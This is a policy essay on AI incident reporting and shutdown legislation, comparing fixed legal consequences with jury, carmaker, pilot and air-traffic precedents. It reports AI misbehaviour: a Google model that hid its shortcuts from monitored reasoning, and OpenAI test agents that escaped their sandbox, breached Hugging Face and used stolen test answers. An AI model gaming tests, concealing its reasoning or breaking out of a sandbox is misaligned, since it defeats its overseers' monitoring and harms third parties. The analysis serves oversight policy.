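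The accounts differ because the bill requires a kill switch but leaves the decision to use it to the department's discretion. The headline of Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers the requirement, while the article explains that the department *could* order a shutdown. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, likewise describes a power to order one. Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) uses "require" for the technical ability and "authorize" for the order. It also describes a graduated framework, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the bill's text only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring the technical means for graduated steps.

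This discretion matters because the bill defines a covered incident broadly. The definition includes a model's unintended conduct if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All of these must occur outside structured testing, but only the first requires harm. An AI agent that changed one of its own safety restrictions without permission could meet the definition even if the change did no damage.

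If the Act required a shutdown, that agent would face the same consequence as one that had killed ten people. The Bloody Code had this defect because it prescribed death for both shoplifting and murder. Lieu and Moran's bill avoids it by letting the Secretary match the order to the incident.

The company would have less freedom once it received an order. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, against $2 million for other violations. The Secretary would set the amount after considering, among other things, whether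 the company had voluntarily disclosed its violation.

### Time-limited suspensions

The FRONTIER Act would also let an official, the Secretary of Commerce, suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only a few ways of contributing, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or evading the developer's control.

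A suspension therefore has a different trigger from a report. A developer that lost control of a model for an hour, with no injuries, would have to tell the Commerce Department. The report might prompt the Secretary to investigate, but it would not by itself establish that a catastrophe was imminent.

A suspension would normally begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgement. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would have 30 days from the application to decide.

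A final order would require a written finding and would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time, and would have to lift all or part of it once the risk had passed. Unlike the fixed 90-day suspension in the invented hospital example, the FRONTIER Act's 90 days are the longest the Secretary could keep an order in force without renewing it. A developer that fixed the fault in a week could apply to have the order lifted and get an answer within 14 days.

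The two federal bills may conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the act. The posted text of the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both texts unchanged, a company could argue that a shutdown order it received from Homeland Security on that ground was unenforceable.

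California's recommendations would give the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. They would also let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The governor's press release does not define an emergency, but it describes both the shutdown and the cap as measures the state would have the authority to impose.

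Only a few months earlier, lawmakers seemed to have dropped the idea of a kill switch. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had included one, and CSIS calls it one of the bill's most controversial parts. In an analysis running to June 2026, CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The idea returned in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It returned mostly as a power for officials rather than an automatic response.

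### The closest things to a fixed consequence

Nearly every fine in these laws and bills is a maximum. The FRONTIER Act contains one exception. A large developer that operates a frontier model without a current registration would owe a fixed $10,000 a day. That comes to $3.65 million a year, and a company counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The penalty is mild for a company of that size, so it should put little pressure on anyone to distort the facts. Whether a company has registered is also easy to check. The attorney general may still decide not to sue for the money.

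Other parts of the FRONTIER Act remove choice at particular stages of an emergency. The largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a licensed outside body that assesses whether they are keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. If this verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If a company violated an emergency order, or was about to, and the attorney general sued, a court would have to order the company to comply. But the Secretary would still make the most important decision, which is whether to issue an order after receiving a referral.

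The EU's rules for high-risk systems are stricter than its rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Article 73 requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident. The authority must therefore respond to a report but can choose how, much like a judge who must pass sentence but has a wide range to choose from.

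A developer could also create a fixed consequence for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes the framework's commitments legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each breach. If a developer promised in its framework to pause a model that crossed a certain threshold, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. But the developer would have written the threshold and could revise it. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer significantly change its framework if it published a justification within 30 days.

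#### Revoking a verifier's licence

The provision most like a mandatory penalty applies to verifiers, not developers. The FRONTIER Act directs a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to write regulations listing the findings that "require" the revocation of a verifier's licence. These include findings that the verifier has lost its independence from the AI industry, that its methods are obsolete, or that a model it approved has failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Once the Under Secretary had made one of these findings, nobody could substitute a warning or a short suspension.

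The Under Secretary would be in much the same position as a juror in a capital case. Suppose a verifier has done 40 sound assessments and then misses a dangerous fault in one model. An Under Secretary who thought revocation too harsh could not choose a milder penalty, but could decline to find that the model had failed. The temptation would be stronger if only two or three other verifiers could take over the work. Unlike a juror, the Under Secretary would act within a public system of oversight, and expert panels could advise on whether to revoke the licence.

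The verifier has a similar problem. If it learned that one of its favourable assessments was no longer valid, it would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The bill protects a verifier that identified a fault and recommended adequate corrections if the developer was to blame for not making them, but not a verifier whose own assessment was deficient. A verifier that discovered its own mistake might therefore have to report something that would make it lose its licence.

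## Who takes the juror's place, and how do AI developers differ from jurors?

The sailors who faced hanging at the *Hesper* trial had no say in whether they were guilty of murder, whereas under SB 53 and similar laws, the company that may suffer from a finding is also the first to make it. American car safety law also leaves this finding to the manufacturer, but attaches a firmer, fixed consequence. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a manufacturer that determines a vehicle has a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within five business days and promptly recall the vehicle.

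General Motors took more than a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars for a faulty ignition switch. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, stalling the car and disabling its airbags. More than a dozen people died. Engineers, executives and regulators all contributed to the delay, and people in similar jobs would handle an AI incident.

### The employee, the executive, the assessor and the regulator

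The first person to classify an AI incident will often be an employee reading logs or a user's complaint. At GM, staff treated stalling cars as a customer convenience issue. GM Authority (2014) quotes the report by Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, which found that staff "completely failed to understand" the effect on the airbags. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas said he had found nobody who deliberately withheld what they considered safety information.

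The outcome resembles a lesser verdict, because GM recorded a deadly defect as a nuisance. But jurors who undervalued stolen cloth knew what it was worth, whereas GM's engineers, according to Valukas, did not know how dangerous the switch was. His account fits the early years better than the later ones. David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said that a supplier told GM about the airbags in 2009 and that a GM engineer spelled out the danger in an email in September 2012 (Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

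GM had also made it harder for engineers to write down the correct finding. Friedman said its training materials discouraged words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". Avoiding the word "defect" may let an engineer avoid deciding whether there is one. According to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*, slides from 2008 told staff to consider how they would react if a major newspaper reported what they said or did.

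An employee is a little like a juror, because the employee usually has less to lose from a finding than the company does. But unlike a juror, the employee draws a salary from the company and may have caused the fault. Fortune's *GM recall issues run long deep and wide* (2014) describes a GM engineer who approved a redesigned switch without giving it a new part number, which concealed the original defect.

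The executive who signs the report is more likely to know what consequences it will have. Senior GM executives had received detailed briefings by about 2012, according to Friedman. Yet a GM team that met on 17 December 2013 did not agree to report the defect, and it did not meet again until 31 January.

An executive in that position resembles a defendant deciding whether to confess. The executive knows more than the authorities, and a report would give them evidence against the company. Reporting makes most sense if the authorities are likely to find out anyway. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), a study of companies that police themselves under a regulator's supervision, makes a similar comparison in its title. Unlike a defendant, who may lawfully stay silent, a company with a reporting duty breaks the law if it says nothing. Still, one doesn't need the history of juries to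 predict that a person facing death will hesitate to confess.

An outside assessor judges somebody else's model, which is closer to a juror's task. Suppose a verifier's finding of imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act automatically triggered a 90-day suspension instead of a referral to the Secretary of Commerce. A verifier that thought the fault easy to fix might call the risk serious but not imminent, much as a jury might choose manslaughter instead of murder. The verifier would also have a commercial motive, because the developer hires it and might not hire it again.

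The regulator who decides whether a trigger has occurred most resembles the jury, because this official judges another party's conduct and has no revenue at stake. Like the Under Secretary deciding whether to revoke a verifier's licence, an official who thought a fixed 90-day suspension absurd for a fault that engineers had repaired in an afternoon could avoid imposing it by finding that the incident fell just outside the definition.

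One kind of critical safety incident occurs only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both the deception and the increased risk are hard to establish. An official applying this definition would have some of the latitude that juries in murder trials had in deciding whether a killing was "premeditated".

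Unlike jurors, regulators usually give reasons, decide many cases and face review by a court. The Delhi judges worked under similar constraints, yet losing the power to be lenient may have made them less willing to convict. GM's history offers no clear example of a lenient regulator. Fortune notes that NHTSA took years to identify the cause of the problem, but it does not describe officials who knew of the defect and spared the company.

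Jury history is therefore more useful for predicting how regulators and assessors will behave than how developers will. But a regulator can only judge the incidents it hears about, just as English juries could only judge the forgers whom bankers chose to prosecute. If developers don't report incidents, the regulator may never have to choose, as jurors did, between a finding that triggers a harsh penalty and one that avoids it.

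### Why a developer has more reason to avoid the finding

A developer that concludes nothing has triggered a shutdown can keep selling its model. This self-interest, which jurors ordinarily lack, gives more reason to expect incidents to go unreported. That expectation also depends less on whether the consequence is fixed, because a company would want to avoid a shutdown even if officials could choose whether to order one.

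Self-interest also changes which cases escape the penalty. Merciful jurors tended to spare defendants for whom death seemed too harsh, but a developer has a motive to hide any incident that would lead to a suspension, even one that plainly deserves it.

#### Choosing whether to look

Unlike jurors, who have to hear the evidence, a developer can decide how hard to look for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to skip its risk assessments or do them badly if it must report only what they find and no law sets a minimum standard for them.

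Deadlines that depend on what the company knows, such as the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours and GM's five days, have the same weakness. GM spent more than seven years investigating why airbags had failed without taking two of the switches apart and comparing them. An investigator working for a dead driver's family made that comparison.

GM may simply have been careless, but a rule that depends on what a company has found rewards carelessness as well as dishonesty. A developer can choose not to look, and can do so without lying or hiding documents. Of all the differences between developers and jurors, this one probably strengthens the prediction most. A regulator could limit this choice by requiring particular tests, but it would first have to know which tests mattered.

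#### Competition

Unlike jurors, AI developers have competitors who can gain when a penalty is imposed. A developer that reports an incident and loses its model for 90 days may permanently lose customers to another company. A competitor whose model has the same fault, but who searched for faults less thoroughly, would remain on the market. Competition therefore strengthens the prediction, especially when customers can easily switch models.

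Rivals also have a motive to expose each other's incidents but must first learn of them. Regulators may feel competitive pressure too if they expect a suspension to send customers to a foreign developer they cannot supervise.

### What makes concealment riskier or less tempting

English jurors have not had to fear a fine for their verdict since Bushell's Case, but a company that conceals an incident can face a penalty. This weakens the prediction if the penalty is large enough and discovery is likely. NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014) required GM to pay $35 million for failing to report the defect on time, the most the law allowed. At the House hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky called this a slap on the wrist for a company with more than $150 billion in revenue. The penalty equaled about two hours of that revenue. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a day's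 revenue for any developer large enough to be subject to it.

Penalties encourage developers to report incidents when they punish concealment, but they can also discourage reporting when they punish the incident itself. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that a voluntary reporting system would not work if the prospect of fines deterred companies from reporting. Individuals may have more to fear than their company does. Fifteen people whom Valukas identified in his report lost their jobs at GM, which could teach their successors either to report sooner or to write less down.

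#### Records

Jurors deliberate in secret, but a company keeps records that investigators can examine later. In its GM inquiry, Valukas's firm interviewed 230 witnesses and reviewed more than 41 million documents in about 70 days. A developer that hides an incident risks a similarly thorough investigation. This weakens the prediction, although the GM inquiry came years too late for the people who died. The 2008 slides also suggest that staff may put less in their reports if they expect outsiders to read them.

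Outsiders sometimes hold their own evidence. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A collision with a bird can leave marks on the aircraft, and people in different jobs may learn of it. If a model evades its controls inside a developer's network, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. Records therefore weaken the prediction most for incidents that harm someone outside the company, and least for near misses.

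#### Staff who disagree

One dissenting juror could prevent a conviction in a capital trial, whereas one dissenting employee can expose an incident that everyone else at the company wants to keep quiet. A developer with hundreds of staff cannot count on all of them staying silent, particularly where the law protects whistleblowers.

GM had about 210,000 employees, but numbers alone did not help. Valukas's report describes an employee named Oakley who was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing, said he found it hard to believe that nobody at GM had the integrity to say it was making a mistake. The possibility of dissent weakens the prediction only to the extent that employees think they can speak up without ruining their careers.

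#### Repeated dealings

A juror typically decides one case, but a developer may deal with the same regulator for years. If officials catch it hiding one incident, it can expect them to doubt its later reports, which gives it a reason to be candid. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, which discusses later work by Short and Toffel, concludes that regulators' "watchful eyes" do more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

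Candour can also put a company at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena expect that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not. A regulator with discretion could make up for this by treating a company with a good record more leniently. Under a fixed-consequence rule, it would have to impose the same 90 days on a company that had always been open as on one that had lied before. Repeated dealings therefore weaken the prediction less when the consequence is fixed.

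#### Money instead of a life

Capital jurors had to look at the person who would die, and a hanging cannot be undone. Suspending a model mostly costs a company money, so a regulator should feel much less moral pressure to avoid a finding that would trigger suspension.

The threshold model used earlier for jurors roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose a regulator puts the harm of wrongly suspending a safe model (W) at 1 and the harm of leaving a dangerous one running (A) at 4. The regulator also thinks the fixed suspension would be longer than necessary even if an incident did occur, and puts the harm from that (H) at 0.5. The regulator should then find that the trigger was met if the probability that it was is above 1 / (1 + 4 − 0.5), or about 0.22. The juror in the earlier example who disliked the death penalty needed a probability of about 0.95.

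These numbers are invented, and a suspension could do much more harm. Hospitals might depend on the model, or 90 days without income might ruin a small developer and put its staff out of work. The Old Bailey evidence on transportation also suggests that people can be reluctant to convict even when the penalty is less severe than death. Even so, this difference considerably weakens the prediction for regulators and assessors. It matters less for the developer, because mercy was never its main reason for avoiding the finding.

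### When AI systems help produce the records

Unlike jurors, AI developers now rely on records that AI systems help produce. Incident reports depend on these records, which include the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the model did not appear to take fewer of them. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts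 stayed roughly constant. The run was small, Google did not use it for any released model, and shortcuts in training tasks are not safety incidents. But the result strengthens the prediction whatever the developer's motives, because an honest company could report everything it found in its records and still miss incidents that its model had left out.

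## Would a fixed consequence discourage reporting?

A developer that finds an incident in its own records has to decide whether to report it. Since the 1990s, economists have studied the same decision in other fields, often asking when polluters will report themselves. They conclude that the decision depends on how a company that reports fares compared with one that keeps quiet. A rule that fixes a single consequence for every incident treats the two companies almost alike.

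### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model someone who has already done something harmful and must decide whether to report it. Reporting brings a guaranteed sanction, while hiding the act brings a larger one only if the authorities find out. In the model, people report if the guaranteed sanction is no larger than the expected sanction for hiding.

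To apply this to a fixed-consequence rule, let F be what a company loses from the consequence once the regulator knows about an incident. Let q be the probability that the regulator discovers a hidden incident, and P the extra penalty for hiding it. A company that reports loses F. A company that hides loses F + P with probability q and otherwise nothing. It therefore reports if

F ≤ q × (F + P)

Suppose a 90-day suspension would cost a developer $200 million (F), the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five (q = 0.2), and the penalty for hiding one (P) is $1 million, California's current maximum. Reporting would cost the company $200 million, while hiding would cost an average of 0.2 × $201 million, or $40.2 million, so the company hides the incident. For reporting to cost no more than hiding, P would have to reach F × (1 − q) / q, or $800 million. If P stayed at $1 million, the company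 would report only if it thought discovery was at least 99.5 percent likely.

Making the suspension longer would not help, because each extra dollar of F adds a dollar to the cost of reporting but only 20 cents to the expected cost of hiding.

Now suppose officials can choose the consequence and usually let a developer that reports an incident fix the fault and carry on. Reporting then costs the developer $20 million on average. If officials would still impose the full suspension on a developer they caught hiding an incident, hiding costs $40.2 million as before, so the developer reports.

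Discretion encourages reporting here only because officials use it to treat a company that reports more leniently. If they were equally lenient about incidents they discovered themselves, hiding would cost 0.2 × $21 million, or $4.2 million, and the company would hide the incident. A legislature could also get the company to report without giving officials discretion, by fixing a short suspension for reported incidents and a long one for hidden ones. In this model, a large consequence discourages reporting when it is much the same whether or not the company comes forward.

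Kaplow and Shavell show that a milder consequence for developers that report incidents need not make developers careless. A developer that plans to hide its incidents already expects to lose only $40.2 million from each one, whatever penalty the statute sets. Charging developers that report $40.2 million would leave that expected loss unchanged, and the regulator would save the cost of tracking them down.

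Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points to another benefit of reporting when a company can repair the damage. Polluters that report a spill can clean it up straight away, whereas those that hide it clean it up only if the authorities catch them. Similarly, a developer hiding the theft of a model could not easily warn the people at risk without revealing the theft.

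Real companies do not calculate this precisely, and q is always a guess. Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders may underestimate the chance or size of a sanction, while others do not realise that they have done anything reportable. A risk-averse company may prefer a certain loss to a gamble, and so be more willing to report than the formula implies. Reporting can also bring later benefits. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that American hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed their own violations were rewarded in later enforcement. The model is therefore better at showing whether a rule encourages or discourages reporting than at predicting how many companies will report.

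### When looking pays

A developer decides how carefully to look for incidents before it decides whether to report them. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that penalising companies for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring those employees, because monitoring deters some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a company deciding whether to monitor its staff. If it does not, five of them break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. The company will therefore not monitor,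 and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

The result depends on the numbers. In another version, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three, so the company expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. It will monitor if doing so costs less than a third of a fine. If the government sets the fine at three times the harm from one offence, to make up for the two in three that escape detection, monitoring saves the company an amount equal to the harm from one offence. Because monitoring actually prevents three offences, the company will still monitor too little.

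Arlen and Kraakman distinguish this kind of policing from measures that prevent wrongdoing without making it easier to detect. A fine for every detected offence gives companies a good reason to invest in prevention. For an AI developer, prevention might mean making its test environment more secure, and policing might mean reviewing what its agents did there. A harsh fixed consequence could therefore lead a developer to build safer systems but learn less about how they fail.

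#### Staying ignorant of a fault

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) considers a company that does not yet know whether it has a problem. It describes how the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado conducted a costly environmental review and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. The state would never have known about the emissions without the review.

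Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose, for illustration, that the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a harm if the company has investigated it and a 15 percent chance if it has not. Detection is more likely after an investigation because it leaves documents, and staff who worked on it may talk. Say the harm is $3 million, the fine is $10 million, and fixing the fault costs $2 million. A company that has investigated faces an expected fine of $3 million, so it will pay for the repair. A company that has not investigated faces an expected fine of $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it does better not to investigate, even if investigating is free.

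The fine in this example is right for a company that knows about its fault but too low for one that does not, so no single fixed fine can be right for both. Pfaff and Sanchirico would therefore make fines depend on how hard the company looked for faults, or on signs of that effort.

They also warn that a company might disclose only its less serious harms, hoping that the regulator will look less hard for the worst ones. A developer could similarly report minor incidents promptly but not report one that would trigger a suspension. A regulator that judged the developer's candour by the number of its reports would overestimate it.

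#### A penalty that ends the company

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen went out of business after its 2002 conviction for destroying documents related to Enron, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, argue that the threat of such a "corporate death penalty" can weaken a company's reasons to monitor its staff, because a company that cannot prevent all wrongdoing may conclude it will probably collapse whatever it does.

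Suppose a company expects ten offences, each with a 30 percent chance of destroying it. Its chance of collapse is about 97 percent. If monitoring halves the number of offences, that chance falls only to 83 percent, which may not seem worth the expense. If each offence instead carried an ordinary fine, halving the offences would halve the expected fines. The argument is much weaker for a company that expects only one offence, because monitoring could remove most of the danger. It is also weaker for a 90-day suspension that the company would survive, since the regulator could impose another after the next incident.

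These arguments about monitoring rest mainly on theory and invented numbers. Coors is a real case, but it is only one company, and it did investigate and disclose. Most evidence on how people respond to the threat of a firm consequence comes from other fields.

### Pilots who hide their symptoms

Like AI developers, airline pilots hold information that the authorities need and bear the consequence of revealing it. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and an approved examiner renews it each year. Under European recommendations, anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending a pilot's medical fitness. Concealing these conditions can be dangerous. The copilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in March 2015 had been severely depressed for several weeks and had not told the airline.

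*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,220 replies to an anonymous online questionnaire sent to members of the main French pilots' union in 2022. Of the pilots who replied, 346 (28 percent) said they had not told their examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate, and 54 percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their career. Many pilots skipped these questions. Among those who answered, the figures were 36 and 78 percent.

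The questionnaire also included a standard anxiety scale. The pilots with the highest scores were the most likely to have withheld symptoms:

| Result on the anxiety scale | Pilots who answered | Withheld symptoms out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 693 | 27% |
| Suspected disorder | 155 | 50% |
| Confirmed disorder | 122 | 68% |

Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a pilot who has never had symptoms has nothing to withhold. But the examiners still lacked information about many of the pilots they most needed to know about.

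American surveys also found widespread avoidance. Of the 3,765 US pilots in the *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, 56 percent reported avoiding health care in some way because they feared losing their flying status. This measure is broader than lying to an examiner, since it includes seeking informal advice and flying with an unexamined symptom. Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* reports that about 27 percent had misrepresented or withheld information. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* found that 42.5 percent of military pilots had withheld information at a medical screening.

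According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 66 percent of paid civilian pilots reported some kind of avoidance, compared with 44 percent of unpaid pilots, who may fly only for recreation. This fits the reporting model, because paid pilots could lose their livelihood and so have a larger F. The two groups probably also differ in other ways, such as age and how often they need a medical examination.

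All these pilots chose to take part, which could distort the results in either direction. Pilots with a grievance about medical rules may have been especially keen to reply, while those with the most to hide may not have responded. The surveys also had no comparison group of similar pilots who could disclose symptoms without risking their certificate.

Besides fearing the loss of their certificate, pilots stay silent because of stigma and a culture of self-reliance, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of the research. In the French survey, 188 pilots said they would not report symptoms even if their career were safe, but more than three times as many said they would report them. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a severe consequence discourages disclosure, although they cannot show how much of the effect comes from the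 consequence being nearly automatic.

*Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, another review, suggests that fear for their careers may also lead pilots to delay treatment until their problems become more severe, which would be worse than missing paperwork. This is similar to Innes's point about clean-up.

### When arrest became compulsory

From the 1980s, many American states required police to arrest anyone they had good reason to believe had committed domestic violence. Before then, officers could separate the couple or give a warning instead. A victim who wanted protection for the night, but did not want a partner jailed, now had a reason not to call. English bankers who refused to prosecute a forger because he might hang had faced a similar choice.

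The economist Radha Iyengar tested this idea in *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?* (2009). She compared changes in homicide in states that adopted mandatory arrest with changes in other states. Killings by intimate partners rose by more than half under the mandatory laws. Iyengar suggested that victims had become less willing to call the police, so violence continued until it turned deadly. Other killings within families, in which the victim is less often the person who reports abuse, appeared to fall, as one would expect if arrest worked when somebody else made the call.

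However, Iyengar's data counted deaths, not calls to the police, so they could support her explanation only indirectly. Studies like hers also compare only a small number of state laws, so misclassifying a few can change the result. When Chin and Cunningham reclassified the laws in *Revisiting the Effect of Warrantless Domestic Violence Arrest Laws on Intimate Partner Homicides* (2019), they found no good evidence that mandatory arrest increased these killings. They did find fewer killings of spouses where the law allowed arrest but did not require it.

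The idea that mandatory arrest discourages calls remains plausible, but the homicide figures no longer give it much support. Iyengar's original result did not hold up when re-examined, so it is not proof that automatic consequences suppress reports.

### Danish air traffic controllers

Danish air traffic controllers once reported very few safety incidents because they feared punishment and exposure in the press. In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory, with possible penalties for controllers who failed to report. The law also kept reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for the incidents they reported, except for accidents or gross negligence.

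Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the aviation safety group GAIN.

In the reporting model's terms, the law cut F nearly to zero for most incidents and raised P. Both changes favour reporting, but we cannot tell from the figures which mattered more. Confidentiality and the attention that the new system received may also have contributed. Many of the extra reports probably concerned minor events that nobody would have thought worth reporting before. There was no comparison group of controllers who stayed under the old rules, but a 65-fold increase in one year is too large to dismiss as chance.

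The Danish case is stronger evidence about the effect of punishment than about the effect of making it automatic. Under the old system, a controller who reported a mistake might be punished, but not automatically, and that uncertain threat seems to have been enough to keep most incidents out of the records. An AI law that left every consequence to officials could therefore also discourage reporting if developers did not trust those officials to be lenient.

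Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. They found that a single system rarely tries both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims often call for opposite designs.

### Carmakers report defects anyway

A fixed consequence does not always stop companies from reporting. American carmakers know that if they report a safety defect, they will have to recall the vehicles. General Motors long delayed its ignition switch recall, but carmakers as a group still announce hundreds of recalls a year, and NHTSA seldom has to order one.

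One reason is that a car defect is hard to hide. Crashes happen in public, drivers complain, mechanics keep seeing the same broken part, and injured people hire lawyers to find the cause. But a high chance of discovery is not enough by itself to make reporting cheaper than hiding. In the earlier example, even if the regulator discovered 90 percent of hidden incidents, hiding would cost the developer $180.9 million on average, while reporting would cost $200 million.

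Carmakers also pay more if they wait, because the faulty part goes into more vehicles and more people are hurt and may sue. The basic model leaves this out by assuming that F is the same no matter when the regulator learns about the incident. Suppose delay would raise the developer's loss from $200 million to $250 million. At a 90 percent chance of discovery, hiding the incident would then cost about $226 million, and the developer would report it.

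The recall figures cannot prove that the fixed consequence has no effect on reporting, because nobody knows how many defects carmakers would report if recalls were optional. The figures do suggest that companies will often accept an expensive consequence if they expect the defect to be discovered anyway and to cost them more by then. An AI developer has less reason to expect either after a near miss recorded only in its own logs.

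## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. The company noticed, and the public learned of the attack within days. A month earlier, a different OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website. Nobody there seems to have noticed, and the Australian government did not hear of the incident for almost three months.

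No rule attached a fixed consequence to either incident, so neither can confirm that such a consequence would reduce reporting. Confirming it would require a comparison with companies or years under a different rule. The incidents show what reporting looked like without a fixed consequence. They also show why a regulator can't conclude much when a developer reports nothing. The developer may not have found the incident yet, the law may not require a report, or the developer may be hiding what it knows.

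### An attack outside the definition

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in an environment that should have had no internet access. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

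The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it. By the time OpenAI had to decide what to say, Hugging Face knew who was responsible, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about an incident that no outsider had seen.

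State law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upward. Nobody was hurt. That left only the category for models that deceive their developer, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions and try to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
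- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks, so this element is arguably met.
- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial loss and was a long way from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage the laws have in mind.

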